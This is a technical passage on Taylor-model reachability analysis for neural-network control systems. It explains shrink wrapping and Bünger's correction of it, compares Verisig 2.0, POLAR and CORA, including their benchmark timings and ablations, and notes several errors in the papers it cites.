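On long runs the remainder can become large despite preconditioning. Shrink wrapping replaces the Taylor model with a slightly larger one that has no remainder. *Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited* (Bünger, 2017) gives an example of how enlarging a set can tighten later bounds. Let y = x + e, with x in [−1, 1] and e in [−0.1, 0.1]. Multiplying this Taylor model by itself gives x² + [−0.21, 0.21], whose range is [−0.21, 1.21]. Shrink wrapping replaces y with 1.1x, which covers the same interval, [−1.1, 1.1]. Its square is 1.21x², whose range is [0, 1.21].

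The variable x originally stood for the initial state, but after shrink wrapping it only labels points in the current set. The new model still contains every possible state, but it no longer shows which initial state leads to which current state.

For several variables, Makino and Berz first remove the constant terms and multiply by the inverse of the linear part. This leaves a polynomial x + S(x), where S holds the nonlinear terms, and a remainder within ±d. They multiply the polynomial by the factor

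q = 1 + d/[(1 − (n − 1)t)(1 − s)],

and then undo the first two operations. Here n is the number of variables, s bounds the size of S, and t bounds its partial derivatives. In their calculation of an asteroid's orbit, d is about 10⁻⁷ and s and t are about 10⁻⁴, so q exceeds 1 by only about 10⁻⁷.

Neher and colleagues give a larger example, with a and b in [−1, 1]:

2 + 4a + a²/2 + [−0.2, 0.2]

1 + 3b + ab + [−0.1, 0.1].

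Dividing by the linear coefficients, 4 and 3, gives d = 0.05 and s = t = 1/3, so q = 1.1125. The new model is 2 + 4.45a + 0.55625a² and 1 + 3.3375b + 1.1125ab. (Neher and colleagues misprint the coefficient 3.3375, which is 267/80, as 287/80.) The new set contains the old one and has about 13 per cent more area.

### Bünger's correction

Makino and Berz stated as a theorem that multiplying by q always produces a set that contains the original one. Bünger showed that this is false. Makino and Berz's proof assumes that multiplying a set by a number above 1 moves its boundary outwards along every axis by at least a certain amount. This holds for a box around the origin, but it can fail for a curved set.

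In Bünger's first counterexample, the polynomial maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₂ + 0.24x₁² − 0.99), and the formula gives q = 2. The corner (1, 1) goes to (1, 0.25). In the doubled set, a point with first coordinate 1 must come from x₁ = 0.5, so its second coordinate is at most 2(1 + 0.06 − 0.99) = 0.14. The doubled set therefore doesn't contain (1, 0.25), although the original set did.

This example has a large constant term, which the normalisation would usually remove. Bünger's second example has only small quadratic terms. It maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₂ + 0.1(x₁² − x₂²)), with a remainder of ±0.005, so q is about 1.0069. The original set contains the point (0.995, 1.005), but the enlarged set reaches only x₂ = 1.0046 at x₁ = 0.995. The gap is small, but the bound is no longer guaranteed. Similar counterexamples exist for nonlinear terms and remainders of any smaller size.

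Bünger's correction stretches the input box before applying the polynomial, so the new model is p(qx) instead of q·p(x). In the simplest version, with a remainder of ±r after normalisation,

q = 1 + r/(1 − nt),

where nt must be less than 1 and t must bound the derivatives of S on the whole stretched box. In the second example q is about 1.0084, and the new set reaches 1.0057 at first coordinate 0.995, which is enough.

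To prove that this always works, Bünger takes any point p(x̂) + v of the original set, where v is an error in the remainder, and looks for an x with p(x) = p(x̂) + v. Because p(x) = x + S(x), this equation is equivalent to x = p(x̂) + v − S(x). The right-hand side maps the box of half-width q − 1 around x̂ into itself, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution in that box, which lies inside the stretched box.

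The derivative bound depends on the size of the stretched box, which depends on q. Bünger's program therefore estimates q in up to three rounds and then verifies it. It also uses a separate factor for each coordinate and tries another method if any factor exceeds 1.01.

The error affected COSY INFINITY and another solver, RIOT, which both used the original formula, and Bünger warns that RIOT may not produce verified results. The corrected version worked well in practice, following the asteroid for about 7.6 years without preconditioning. With the original shrink wrapping alone, COSY followed the asteroid for 2.75 years but not 5.5, and it reached 23 years when it also used QR preconditioning.

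### When shrink wrapping fails

Both the original and the corrected method need the inverse of the linear part, which causes problems when the set becomes very thin. Suppose a set has a half-width of 1 in one direction and 0.001 in the other, with a remainder of ±0.001 in both. Normalisation turns the remainder in the thin direction into ±1, so the original formula gives q = 2. This factor also doubles the set's width in the long direction, where the remainder is only ±0.001. Separate factors prevent this when the thin direction is parallel to an axis.

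Neher and colleagues tested COSY on three linear differential equations, each with three variables that started in [0.999, 1.001]. The table gives the computed bounds on the first variable at time 100.

| Motion | Neither technique | Shrink wrapping | QR preconditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction | ±3.7 × 10²² | ±1.5 × 10¹¹¹ | [0.1456, 0.1473] |
| Rotation | ±7.9 × 10³⁶ | [1.4922, 1.4952] | [1.4922, 1.4952] |
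| Contraction and rotation | ±9.2 × 10⁴³ | ±1.6 × 10¹⁰⁷ | [1.3459, 1.3486] |

Shrink wrapping works for the pure rotation, which keeps the set's shape. When the set contracts at different rates in different directions, the linear part becomes nearly singular and shrink wrapping makes the bounds far worse. This matters for closed-loop systems, because a good controller often contracts the set of states. Strong nonlinearity also limits shrink wrapping, because s and t must stay small. Xie and Alanwar found that shrink wrapping in TMJets, JuliaReach's Taylor model solver, helped on a pendulum only when its motion was nearly linear.

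### The box version in Verisig 2.0

Verisig 2.0 uses a simpler form of shrink wrapping. If the Taylor model of a state variable has the interval bound [a, b], the program replaces the whole model by

(a + b)/2 + x(b − a)/2,

with a fresh variable x in [−1, 1] for each state variable. It does this when the remainder exceeds both 10⁻⁶ and 1 per cent of the model's total range. Ivanov and colleagues report that the simpler form lost no precision in their initial experiments. It needs no inverse, and Bünger's counterexamples do not affect it, because an interval bound always contains the original range.

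However, the new box doesn't preserve relationships between the state variables. Suppose two of them both have the Taylor model x + [−0.02, 0.02], with the same x in [−1, 1]. Their difference lies within ±0.04. The remainder is about 2 per cent of the range, so the program replaces both models with 1.02x₁ and 1.02x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent. The bound on the difference is now ±2.04, 51 times as wide. The polynomial version of shrink wrapping cannot handle this case because the linear part has no inverse.

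The loss is smaller when the set already resembles a box. In Neher and colleagues' example with q = 1.1125, the box version with term-by-term range bounding gives 2.25 + 4.45a and 1 + 4.1b. Its area is 35 per cent larger than the original set's, compared with 13 per cent for the polynomial version. The thresholds are meant to keep the program from discarding useful dependence too often.

### Tests on ten systems

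Ivanov and colleagues compared Verisig 2.0 with the older Verisig, ReachNN* and NNV on ten systems with 17 networks in total. The task was to prove that the system reaches a goal set from every state in the starting set. Verisig 2.0 succeeded for 16 networks and the older Verisig for 11. ReachNN* succeeded for 9 of the 13 networks it could handle. NNV could also handle 13 but failed on all of them, which Ivanov and colleagues attribute mainly to its optimisation for ReLU.

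The table shows selected running times in seconds. B1 to B5 are small systems with two or three state variables.

| System | Hidden layers | Verisig 2.0, 40 cores | Verisig 2.0, 1 core | Verisig | ReachNN* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2 | 2 × 20, tanh | failed | failed | failed | failed |
| B2 | 2 × 20, sigmoid | 6 | 8 | 12 | 32 |
| B5 | 3 × 100, tanh | 48 | 168 | failed | failed |
| B5 | 3 × 100, sigmoid | 51 | 196 | 1,063 | 31 |
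| TORA | 3 × 20, sigmoid | 50 | 83 | 136 | 13,402 |
| Cruise control | 3 × 20, tanh | 529 | 1,512 | failed | crashed |
| Mountain Car | 2 × 16, sigmoid | 48 | 52 | 33 | not supported |
| Mountain Car | 2 × 200, sigmoid | 1,241 | 4,311 | failed | not supported |
| Quadrotor | 2 × 20, tanh | 636 | 697 | 703 | not supported |
| Racing car | 2 × 64, tanh | 3,411 | 3,654 | 52,021 | not supported |

Ivanov and colleagues report that Verisig 2.0 is up to 21 times faster than Verisig, on the sigmoid version of B5, and up to 268 times faster than ReachNN*, on TORA. Verisig 2.0 used 40 cores for both results, while Verisig does not support parallel execution. With one core for each tool, the speed-up over Verisig on B5 falls to 5.4 times. The largest single-core speed-up over Verisig is 14 times, on the racing car, and most of the others are between 1 and 2.5 times. ReachNN* ran on a graphics processor.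 Even on one core, Verisig 2.0 is 161 times faster than ReachNN* on TORA, which has four state variables, but it is slower on the sigmoid version of B5, which has three.

Neurons in the same layer do not depend on each other, so Verisig 2.0 can process them on separate cores. Using 40 cores made it at most 3.8 times faster. The speedup was largest for wide networks, because the program spends a larger share of its running time on the network when the network is wide. For the racing car, the extra cores reduced the running time by only 7 per cent.

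The additional proofs are stronger evidence than the speed-ups that the new techniques reduce error, because extra processors can shorten the run time but do not tighten the bounds. The older Verisig failed on cruise control, the wide Mountain Car network and the tanh version of B5 because its error grew too large. But the comparison comes from the Verisig 2.0 paper itself, and several starting sets were small; the racing car's, for example, was only 5 millimetres wide in each position coordinate.

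Ivanov and colleagues do not explain why every tool failed on the tanh version of B2. Rapid remainder growth is a plausible cause, because B2 has the widest starting set of B1 to B5 and a tanh neuron can pass on up to four times as much of its input error as a sigmoid neuron. The developers of POLAR later found larger systems on which Verisig 2.0 fails.

On Mountain Car, the remainder for the car's position grew much faster with 200 neurons per layer than with 16, which is consistent with each neuron adding the errors of all its inputs. Shrink wrapping reset the remainder to zero each time, but it soon grew again. Ivanov and colleagues caution that remainder growth also depends on the size and shape of the true reachable sets, and they did not separate these effects.

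### Keeping the polynomial and replacing only the remainder

*Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* extends Verisig to controllers that use gradient descent instead of a neural network. At each control step, the controller plans several future control inputs by taking a fixed number of descent steps on a cost function. The verification algorithm does not use QR preconditioning. It keeps the box version of shrink wrapping for the physical state, but boxing all the variables together, such as a planar quadcopter's six state variables and eight planned control values, would cause large errors.

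For the planned controls, the program therefore keeps the polynomial and replaces only the remainder [a, b] with (a + b)/2 + z(b − a)/2, where z is a new variable in [−1, 1]. This does not enlarge the range, and the controls still depend on the state. In the example of two variables that both have the model x + [−0.02, 0.02], this would keep their difference within ±0.04.

The disadvantage is that every remainder adds a variable. At order 4, going from 6 variables to 14 raises the number of terms in a dense polynomial from 210 to 3,060. To limit this growth, the program bounds the terms that contain the new variables and moves them back into the remainder. It does this before introducing another set of variables and before passing the control input to the plant.

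Unlike the Verisig 2.0 tests, these experiments switched the techniques off one at a time. Without shrink wrapping, the bounds were too loose to verify either the quadcopter or a cart balancing a pole. The quadcopter's bounds stayed fairly tight without symbolic remainders, but the cart needed both techniques. On one core, computing five seconds of motion took about 71 minutes for the quadcopter and 5.4 hours for the cart. The starting sets were only 0.00002 metres wide in each position coordinate for the quadcopter and 0.0001 metres wide for the cart.

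## POLAR: Bernstein polynomials and symbolic remainders

POLAR, short for "polynomial arithmetic", computes Taylor models of a network layer by layer, as Verisig 2.0 does, but changes two steps. For each neuron, it computes both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial of the activation and keeps whichever gives the smaller remainder. It also carries inherited errors through the layers as matrices and converts them to intervals only at the end, so that errors can cancel between layers. Huang and colleagues argue that ordinary composition of Taylor models often causes overestimation, even with preconditioning and shrink wrapping.

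### Bernstein polynomials for one neuron

ReachNN's sample count grows exponentially with the number of network inputs, but an activation function has only one input. For a polynomial of order k, POLAR therefore needs only k + 1 values of the activation per neuron. If the neuron's input z lies in [a, b], the Bernstein polynomial of the activation σ is

p(z) = Σ σ(a + s(b − a)/k)·C(k, s)·tˢ(1 − t)ᵏ⁻ˢ, summed over s = 0, …, k,

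where t = (z − a)/(b − a) runs from 0 to 1. For tanh on [−2, 2] at order 3, the formula uses the values ±0.964 at the ends of the interval and ±0.583 at ±2/3. The result is 0.580z − 0.0245z³.

The factors C(k, s)·tˢ(1 − t)ᵏ⁻ˢ are nonnegative and sum to 1, so p(z) is a weighted average of values of σ. It therefore stays within σ's range on the interval, whereas a Taylor polynomial can leave that range.

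Huang and colleagues give a different reason for preferring Bernstein polynomials on some intervals, but it is incorrect. They say that an order-k Bernstein polynomial agrees with the function at k + 1 points, when in general it agrees only at the two ends. For example, the order-2 Bernstein polynomial of x² on [0, 1] is (x + x²)/2, which equals 3/8 at the midpoint instead of 1/4. In an earlier version of the paper, where they used Bernstein polynomials for every activation, they also wrongly say that these are always more accurate than Taylor expansions of the same order. On [−0.5, 0.5], the order-3 Bernstein polynomial of tanh is off by up to 0.0109 and the Taylor cubic by only 0.0038. These mistakes do not affect the guarantee, because POLAR bounds the error of each polynomial separately.

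### Why a finite number of samples is enough

To bound the error of a Bernstein polynomial, POLAR divides [a, b] into m equal cells and compares p with σ at the midpoint of each. It takes the largest difference and adds L(b − a)/m, where L is a Lipschitz constant of σ on the interval. The remainder is then [−ε, ε] with

ε = max |p(zₛ) − σ(zₛ)| + L(b − a)/m, over the midpoints z₁, …, z_m.

This is ReachNN's error bound for a single variable. Within each cell, σ and p each differ from their values at the midpoint by at most L(b − a)/(2m), and the added term accounts for both differences.

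The limit L also applies to p because the derivative of p is a weighted average of the slopes of σ between neighbouring points used to construct p, and none of these slopes exceeds L in size. The argument fails for Taylor polynomials. The Taylor cubic of tanh, z − z³/3, has slope −3 at z = 2, while the slope of tanh stays between 0 and 1, so the cubic's error could change much faster between samples than the error formula allows.

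With one variable, 100 cells need 100 samples, however many inputs the network has. In *ReachNN*, Huang and colleagues also tighten L by using the neuron's actual range. For a sigmoid whose output stays between 0.9 and 0.95, the slope is at most 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the sigmoid as a whole.

The table compares the two kinds of error bound for tanh at order 3, with L = 1 and 100 samples.

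| Range of z | Taylor, Lagrange bound | Bernstein, true largest error | Bernstein, sampled bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.5, 0.5] | 0.0107 | 0.0109 | 0.0209 |
| [−1, 1] | 0.170 | 0.0624 | 0.0824 |
| [−2, 2] | 2.72 | 0.213 | 0.253 |

The Taylor bound is half as wide as the sampled one on the narrow interval and more than ten times as wide on the wide interval. The order-3 Lagrange bound grows with the fourth power of the interval's width. The error of a Bernstein polynomial grows at most with the square, since it never exceeds (b − a)²/(8k) times the largest second derivative. This slower growth helps on wide intervals, but the error also shrinks more slowly as the interval narrows. More samples would help only a little on the narrow interval, because even the true Bernstein error slightly exceeds the Taylor bound.

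Bernstein polynomials are not the most accurate choice on wide intervals either. On [−2, 2], the Bernstein cubic's error in approximating tanh is more than four times that of the fitted cubic from the two-neuron example. POLAR uses Bernstein polynomials despite this because their formula works for any continuous activation, including ReLU.

### Choosing after composition

A program could pick the polynomial with the smaller error bound on [a, b]. POLAR instead substitutes the Taylor model of z into both polynomials and compares the remainders that come out. Huang and colleagues justify the extra work with an example in which the closer polynomial gives the wider result. Two enclosures of the sigmoid are

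0.5 + 0.25x − 0.02083x³ + [−0.00008, 0.00019]

0.5 + 0.24855x − 0.00458x³ + [−0.00024, 0.00024].

The upper polynomial is the Taylor cubic about 0, and the coefficients of the lower one match the order-3 Bernstein polynomial on [−0.3, 0.3]. Before substitution, the Taylor remainder is a little over half as wide as the Bernstein remainder. The input x has the Taylor model 0.1y − 0.1y² + [−0.1, 0.1], with y in [−1, 1]. After substituting this model at order 3, Huang and colleagues report a remainder of [−0.0466, 0.0477] for the Taylor cubic and ±0.0253 for the Bernstein cubic. Wang and colleagues give the same figures in *POLAR-Express*.

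The Taylor figure appears to be almost double the correct value. Multiplying the input's remainder of ±0.1 by the linear coefficient gives ±0.0250 for the Taylor cubic and ±0.0249 for the Bernstein cubic. The rules for multiplication and truncation give x³ a remainder of [−0.026, 0.021]. Multiplying this by the cubic coefficient adds at most 0.0005 on either side for Taylor (−0.02083) and at most 0.0001 for Bernstein (−0.00458). With the approximation errors included, the totals are [−0.0255, 0.0257] for Taylor and ±0.0252 for Bernstein.

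The Bernstein cubic still gives the smaller remainder, but by less than 2 per cent. Its cubic coefficient is less than a quarter of the Taylor one, so it passes on less of the error already in x, and this outweighs its looser fit. The example therefore supports comparing after composition, but it gives no reason to expect a large gain, because nearly all of both remainders comes from the input's error multiplied by a slope of about 1/4, which no choice of polynomial can avoid.

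POLAR makes the choice separately for each neuron, but the smallest remainder in one layer may not lead to the smallest remainder at the network's output. The same is true of linear bounds. In the two-neuron network, looser lines with matching slopes gave tighter output bounds than CROWN's lines did.

The earlier version of POLAR shows why it is useful to choose between Taylor and Bernstein polynomials. It used Bernstein polynomials everywhere and failed on the sigmoid version of B2, which ReachNN* and Verisig 2.0 could both verify. Huang and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to truncation. Dropping the highest terms of a Taylor polynomial leaves the lower-order Taylor polynomial, which is still a good approximation, but a truncated Bernstein polynomial is no longer a Bernstein polynomial, because changing the order changes all the coefficients. The 2022 version, which can also use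 Taylor polynomials, verified the system in 9 seconds.

### Keeping the remainder symbolic

POLAR's other addition deals with errors that a layer inherits. Ordinary Taylor model arithmetic encloses these errors in a new box at every layer, so overestimation accumulates, which is called the wrapping effect. *Decomposed Reachability Analysis for Nonlinear Systems* (Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2016) introduced a way to reduce this effect for differential equations, and POLAR adapts it to network layers.

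Suppose the network's input is p₁ + e₁, where p₁ is a vector of polynomials and the error e₁ lies in the box I₁. In layer i, the program splits each activation polynomial into its linear term and the rest. The linear coefficients form a diagonal matrix Qᵢ, and rᵢ stands for the constant and higher-degree terms. The interval Eᵢ contains the approximation errors of the activations. With weights W₁ and biases b₁, the output of layer 1 is

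Q₁W₁p₁ + Q₁b₁ + r₁(W₁(p₁ + e₁) + b₁) + (an error in E₁) + Q₁W₁e₁.

The program computes everything except the last term as an ordinary Taylor model, with polynomial q₁ and remainder J₁. It leaves Q₁W₁e₁ unevaluated and stores the matrix Q₁W₁ and the box I₁. This pair is called a symbolic remainder.

The input of layer 2 is therefore q₁ + j₁ + Q₁W₁e₁, with j₁ in J₁. Its linear part multiplies each of these three terms by Q₂W₂. The program combines Q₂W₂q₁ with the biases, the nonlinear terms and the new approximation errors into a Taylor model q₂ + J₂. The output of layer 2 then lies in

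q₂ + J₂ + Q₂W₂J₁ + Q₂W₂Q₁W₁I₁.

The program multiplies the matrices Q₂W₂ and Q₁W₁ before it applies them to I₁. After i layers, the original error appears as QᵢWᵢ···Q₁W₁I₁, and every later remainder Jⱼ has its own matrix. At the output, the program computes an interval for each product once and adds the intervals.

A small example shows the gain. Let both layers have the linear part

M = QW with rows (1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, −1/2).

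The absolute values in each row of M add up to 1, so interval arithmetic passes an error of ±0.1 in each coordinate through both layers without reducing it. The off-diagonal terms of M·M cancel, leaving rows (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2), so the symbolic remainder is ±0.05. If each layer also adds a new error of ±0.01, the final remainder is ±0.12 with intervals and ±0.07 with symbolic remainders. After ten layers without new errors, the interval would still be ±0.1, while the symbolic remainder would be about ±0.003.

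The gain can be much larger in wide layers. With 64 neurons per layer, weights of size 1/8 and slopes near 1, two layers multiply an interval remainder by 64. If the signs of the weights are random, most terms in the product of the two weight matrices cancel. The entries of the product again have a root-mean-square size of about 1/8, and the absolute values in a row add up to roughly 6.4, which is the factor for a symbolic remainder. A third layer would raise the interval factor to 512 but leave the symbolic factor near 6.4. Trained weights are not random, so real networks may gain less.

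### What stays an interval

Symbolic remainders cover only the linear part of each activation. The program must still insert the inherited error as an interval into the higher-degree terms rᵢ. For a sigmoid expanded about c, the slope changes across the neuron's range at a relative rate of at most |1 − 2σ(c)|, to first order. At c = 1 this rate is 0.46. The share of the passed-on error that depends on the changing slope, and so stays an interval, is about 5 per cent if the neuron's input varies by ±0.1 and nearly half if it varies by ±1. Symbolic remainders therefore work best when the ranges are narrow, and lose much of their effect as the bounds grow.

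Huang and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons and one output, all sigmoid. At order 2, Bernstein polynomials alone gave an output remainder of ±0.132, and adding symbolic remainders cut it to ±0.069. The resulting Taylor model is still close to a plain interval, because its polynomial part varies by only about ±0.012 over the input box.

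They also report that plain Taylor arithmetic failed on this network, with remainders near 10²³ in the first hidden layer. Wide input ranges alone cannot explain remainders this large. No weight exceeds 3 in absolute value, so no first-layer input varies by more than about ±9.5. The sigmoid's third derivative never exceeds 1/8, which limits the order-2 Lagrange remainder to 18. The failure was therefore probably due to a very loose bound on the derivative, and finding the derivative's extrema exactly, as Verisig does for low orders, would have avoided it.

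### The cost of the matrices

At layer i, the program multiplies each of the i − 1 stored matrices by QᵢWᵢ. A network with M hidden layers needs about M²/2 of these matrix products, so the computation for this step grows with the square of the depth, while the computation for ordinary propagation grows linearly. The program also has to store one matrix and one box per layer. No matrix has more rows or columns than the widest layer has neurons.

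The extra computation is small for networks of the size used as controllers. A product of two 64 × 64 matrices takes about 262,000 multiplications. Three hidden layers and an output layer need at most six such products, or 1.6 million multiplications. The polynomial arithmetic for a 12-input controller at order 4 takes about 11.4 million multiplications per layer with dense polynomials. Even with 50 hidden layers, the matrix products would need about 330 million multiplications, compared with 570 million for the dense polynomials.

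### The 2022 comparison

Huang and colleagues tested POLAR on the systems from the *ReachNN* and *Verisig 2.0* papers and on two larger systems. The table gives running times in seconds for the sigmoid and tanh networks. POLAR and Verisig 2.0 each ran on one core, and ReachNN* ran with GPU acceleration.

| System | State variables | Hidden layers | POLAR | Verisig 2.0 | ReachNN* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
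| B1 | 2 | 2 × 20, sigmoid | 17 | 47 | 75 |
| B1 | 2 | 2 × 20, tanh | 20 | 46 | not proved |
| B2 | 2 | 2 × 20, sigmoid | 9 | 7 | 13 |
| B2 | 2 | 2 × 20, tanh | 3 | not proved | 73 |
| B3 | 2 | 2 × 20, sigmoid | 36 | 44 | 146 |
| B3 | 2 | 2 × 20, tanh | 26 | 38 | 137 |
| B4 | 3 | 2 × 20, sigmoid | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| B4 | 3 | 2 × 20, tanh | 3 | 10 | 21 |
| B5 | 3 | 3 × 100, sigmoid | 76 | 190 | 27 |
| B5 | 3 | 3 × 100, tanh | 76 | 179 | not proved |
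| TORA | 4 | 3 × 20, sigmoid | 21 | 83 | 13,350 |
| TORA | 4 | 3 × 20, tanh | 19 | 70 | 2,416 |
| Cruise control | 6 | 3 × 20, tanh | 343 | 3,344 | not proved |
| Path-following drone | 6 | 2 × 20, tanh | 61 | 652 | not supported |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64, sigmoid | 201 | not proved | not supported |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64, sigmoid | 1,533 | not proved | not supported |

POLAR verified all 16 networks, Verisig 2.0 verified 13, and ReachNN* verified 10 of the 13 it could handle. Huang and colleagues also ran NNV but could not prove any of the properties with it.

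The POLAR paper reports that POLAR was on average 8 times and at most 94 times faster than the next-fastest tool. The factor of 94 comes from a TORA network with both ReLU and tanh, which took POLAR 15 seconds and ReachNN* 1,413. ReachNN* was the only competitor on that network because Verisig 2.0 cannot handle ReLU. On the sigmoid and tanh networks that both POLAR and Verisig 2.0 verified, POLAR was between 1.2 and 11 times faster, except on the sigmoid version of B2, where it was slightly slower. ReachNN* was almost three times as fast as POLAR on the sigmoid version of B5.

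The running times depend heavily on the settings. Huang and colleagues used the same settings for every tool, and they say these were not the best for POLAR. With a longer integration step and order 4, POLAR finished B1 in 0.5 seconds. Wang and colleagues later tuned the settings for each system. Their single-threaded version of POLAR-Express, which is identical to POLAR on networks without ReLU, verified cruise control in under 5 seconds instead of 343. Settings may also explain why ReachNN* verified the tanh version of B2 in these tests after failing on it in the Verisig 2.0 tests.

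The two larger systems are better evidence of progress, because the older tools could not finish analyzing them. POLAR followed the attitude-control system, a rotating rigid body with three control inputs, for 30 control steps. Verisig 2.0 crashed after a few steps because its remainder exploded. NNV split the set of states many times and reached step 25 before running out of memory.

The quadrotor has 12 state variables and three control inputs. POLAR computed all 50 control steps in 1,533 seconds. Verisig 2.0 needed more than five hours for the first three steps, and at the fourth its remainders reached about 10¹⁵. NNV ran out of memory during the first step.

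### Switching the techniques off

Huang and colleagues also tested POLAR's two techniques separately on the quadrotor, with four sizes of initial set and three orders. The table gives the width of the remainder for one state variable after 50 steps. The radius is half the width of the initial set.

| Radius | Order | Neither technique | Symbolic remainders | Bernstein option | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
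| 0.05 | 2 | 0.00075 | 0.00013 | 0.00068 | 0.00012 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.00052 | 0.000065 | 0.00050 | 0.000065 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 0.00049 | 0.000062 | 0.00047 | 0.000062 |
| 0.1 | 2 | failed | 0.0023 | 0.010 | 0.0011 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.0018 | 0.00022 | 0.0017 | 0.00022 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.0016 | 0.00019 | 0.0015 | 0.00019 |
| 0.2 | 2 | failed | failed | failed | failed |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.0090 | 0.0019 | 0.0078 | 0.0016 |
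| 0.2 | 4 | 0.0050 | 0.00092 | 0.0047 | 0.00081 |
| 0.4 | 2 | failed | failed | failed | failed |
| 0.4 | 3 | failed | failed | failed | failed |
| 0.4 | 4 | failed | failed | failed | 0.037 |

Symbolic remainders account for most of the improvement. At radius 0.1 and order 3, they cut the width from 0.0018 to 0.00022, a factor of 8, and the running time from 352 to 287 seconds. The running time falls because narrower sets require less work in the later steps, which saves more time than the matrix products add. At radius 0.2 the factor falls to about 5, which is consistent with a larger share of the error passing through the nonlinear terms.

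Raising the order helps much less. At radius 0.1, going from order 3 to order 4 without either technique narrows the remainder by about 11 per cent. Order 3 with symbolic remainders gives a remainder one-seventh as wide as order 4 gives without them.

The Bernstein option significantly improved the bounds only in the hardest cases, although Huang and colleagues say that each technique does so when used alone. Where the plain method succeeded, the option narrowed the remainder by 4 to 13 per cent. It made the difference between failure and success in two cases: at radius 0.1 and order 2, where the plain method failed, and at radius 0.4 and order 4, where only the combination of both techniques completed all 50 steps.

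POLAR also seldom chose the Bernstein polynomial. Fifty steps with three layers of 64 neurons involve 9,600 activations. With both techniques enabled, the share of Bernstein polynomials never exceeded 5 per cent, and at radii 0.05 and 0.1 and orders 3 and 4, POLAR used none. In the successful run at radius 0.4, the share was 3.25 per cent, or about 310 activations, and without the Bernstein option the run failed. This fits the comparison for tanh above. While the neurons' input ranges are narrow, the Lagrange bound is tighter than the sampled one. When a few of the ranges become wide, the Bernstein polynomial keeps their remainders from growing so large that they ruin every later step.

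All the networks in this test used sigmoid activations. The Taylor series of tanh has a smaller radius of convergence than that of sigmoid, so the Bernstein option might matter more for tanh networks, but the paper doesn't include an ablation on them.

In the ablation, POLAR without either technique completed 50 steps in 761 seconds at radius 0.2 and order 4, while Verisig 2.0 spent hours on three steps at radius 0.4. The runs are not directly comparable because the sets differ in size, but a gap this large suggests that differences between the programs other than these two techniques explain part of POLAR's speed.

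### Larger networks and larger initial sets

To test POLAR on larger networks, Huang and colleagues trained quadrotor controllers with 2, 3, 4 and 5 hidden layers and 64, 100, 150 and 200 neurons per layer. The largest has 1,000 hidden neurons, compared with 192 in the main test. With an initial radius of 0.05, POLAR proved that every controller brings the quadrotor to its target set at step 50. Running times rose with both width and depth, to about 2,500 seconds at most. All the Taylor models are polynomials in the same 12 variables, so extra neurons add polynomials but do not make each one larger.

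Larger initial sets were much harder. The table shows the results for the network with three layers of 64 neurons, at order 4 with both techniques.

| Radius | Running time (seconds) | Width of the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 270 | 0.000062 |
| 0.1 | 304 | 0.00019 |
| 0.2 | 396 | 0.00081 |
| 0.4 | 1,533 | 0.037 |

Doubling the radius from 0.05 to 0.1 increased the running time by 13 per cent and tripled the remainder's width. Doubling it from 0.2 to 0.4 nearly quadrupled the time and made the remainder 46 times wider. Huang and colleagues attribute the longer running time to the number of polynomial terms the program must keep. Many high-degree terms are small enough to drop on a small set but become significant on a larger one.

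The running times support this explanation. With dense polynomials in 12 variables, going from order 3 to order 4 should increase the work per layer about fivefold, but at radius 0.1, POLAR's total time rose only from 287 to 304 seconds. The polynomials were probably far from dense, although time spent on steps that do not depend on the order could also have hidden some of the increase.

Splitting the large set into smaller ones would not have saved time. Halving the radius-0.4 set along just six of the 12 state variables would produce 64 pieces. At 396 seconds each, they would take about seven hours on one core, compared with 26 minutes for the single run.

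## CORA and JuliaReach: polynomial zonotopes and conversion to zonotopes

POLAR stores a matrix for each inherited error so that errors can cancel in later layers. CORA, a MATLAB toolbox for reachability analysis, gets a similar effect by storing the errors as vectors inside the set, and it usually approximates each neuron by a quadratic. JuliaReach simplifies the network analysis further by using only linear sets inside the network, and it keeps Taylor models for the plant.

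### Polynomial zonotopes

A zonotope consists of all points c + β₁g₁ + … + β_q·g_q. The centre c and the generators g are fixed vectors, and each factor β ranges over [−1, 1]. A polynomial zonotope has further generators, each multiplied by a product of powers of other factors α, which also range over [−1, 1]. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, give this example in the plane:

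(4, 4) + α₁(2, 0) + α₂(1, 2) + α₁³α₂(2, 2) + β₁(1, 0).

α₁ and α₂ are called dependent factors, because each can affect several generators, and β₁ is called an independent factor, because it affects only one. The α terms can describe curved and non-convex sets, which an ordinary zonotope cannot.

A list of Taylor models, one per coordinate, is a special case of a polynomial zonotope. The polynomials give the α terms, and each remainder gives one independent generator parallel to that coordinate's axis. A general polynomial zonotope can have any number of independent generators, pointing in any direction.

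To find the range of a coordinate, CORA bounds each term separately, using [0, 1] for products in which all exponents are even and [−1, 1] for the rest. In the example, this gives [−2, 10] for the first coordinate, whose true range is [0, 10]. The method is fast, which matters because CORA needs such a range for every neuron, but it reintroduces some of the dependency problem.

### A quadratic for each neuron

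A layer's weights and biases can be applied to a polynomial zonotope exactly, so only the activations need an approximation. For each neuron, CORA computes an interval [l, u] that contains the input z, then approximates the activation on that interval with a quadratic. One option is the second-order Taylor expansion at the midpoint, as in Verisig 2.0. Another is a least-squares fit to ten evenly spaced points on the curve.

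For tanh on [0, 2], the two options give

0.762 + 0.420(z − 1) − 0.320(z − 1)² (Taylor)

0.757 + 0.469(z − 1) − 0.279(z − 1)² (fit).

The Taylor quadratic has a maximum error of 0.102, at z = 2, while the fitted quadratic has an error of at most 0.018. Kochdumper and colleagues likewise found that fitting usually works better for sigmoid and tanh. CORA can also use a straight line, with the same slope and error bounds as DeepPoly's parallel lines.

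CORA bounds the error by sampling, as POLAR does for Bernstein polynomials, but it fixes the precision in advance, at 0.001 in the published tests. It calculates how fast the difference between the activation and the quadratic can change, and spaces the samples accordingly. The fit above needs about 2,200 samples. (The printed formula for the spacing uses the quadratic's largest slope in a place where the derivation requires its smallest, so a program that follows it could space the samples too widely.)

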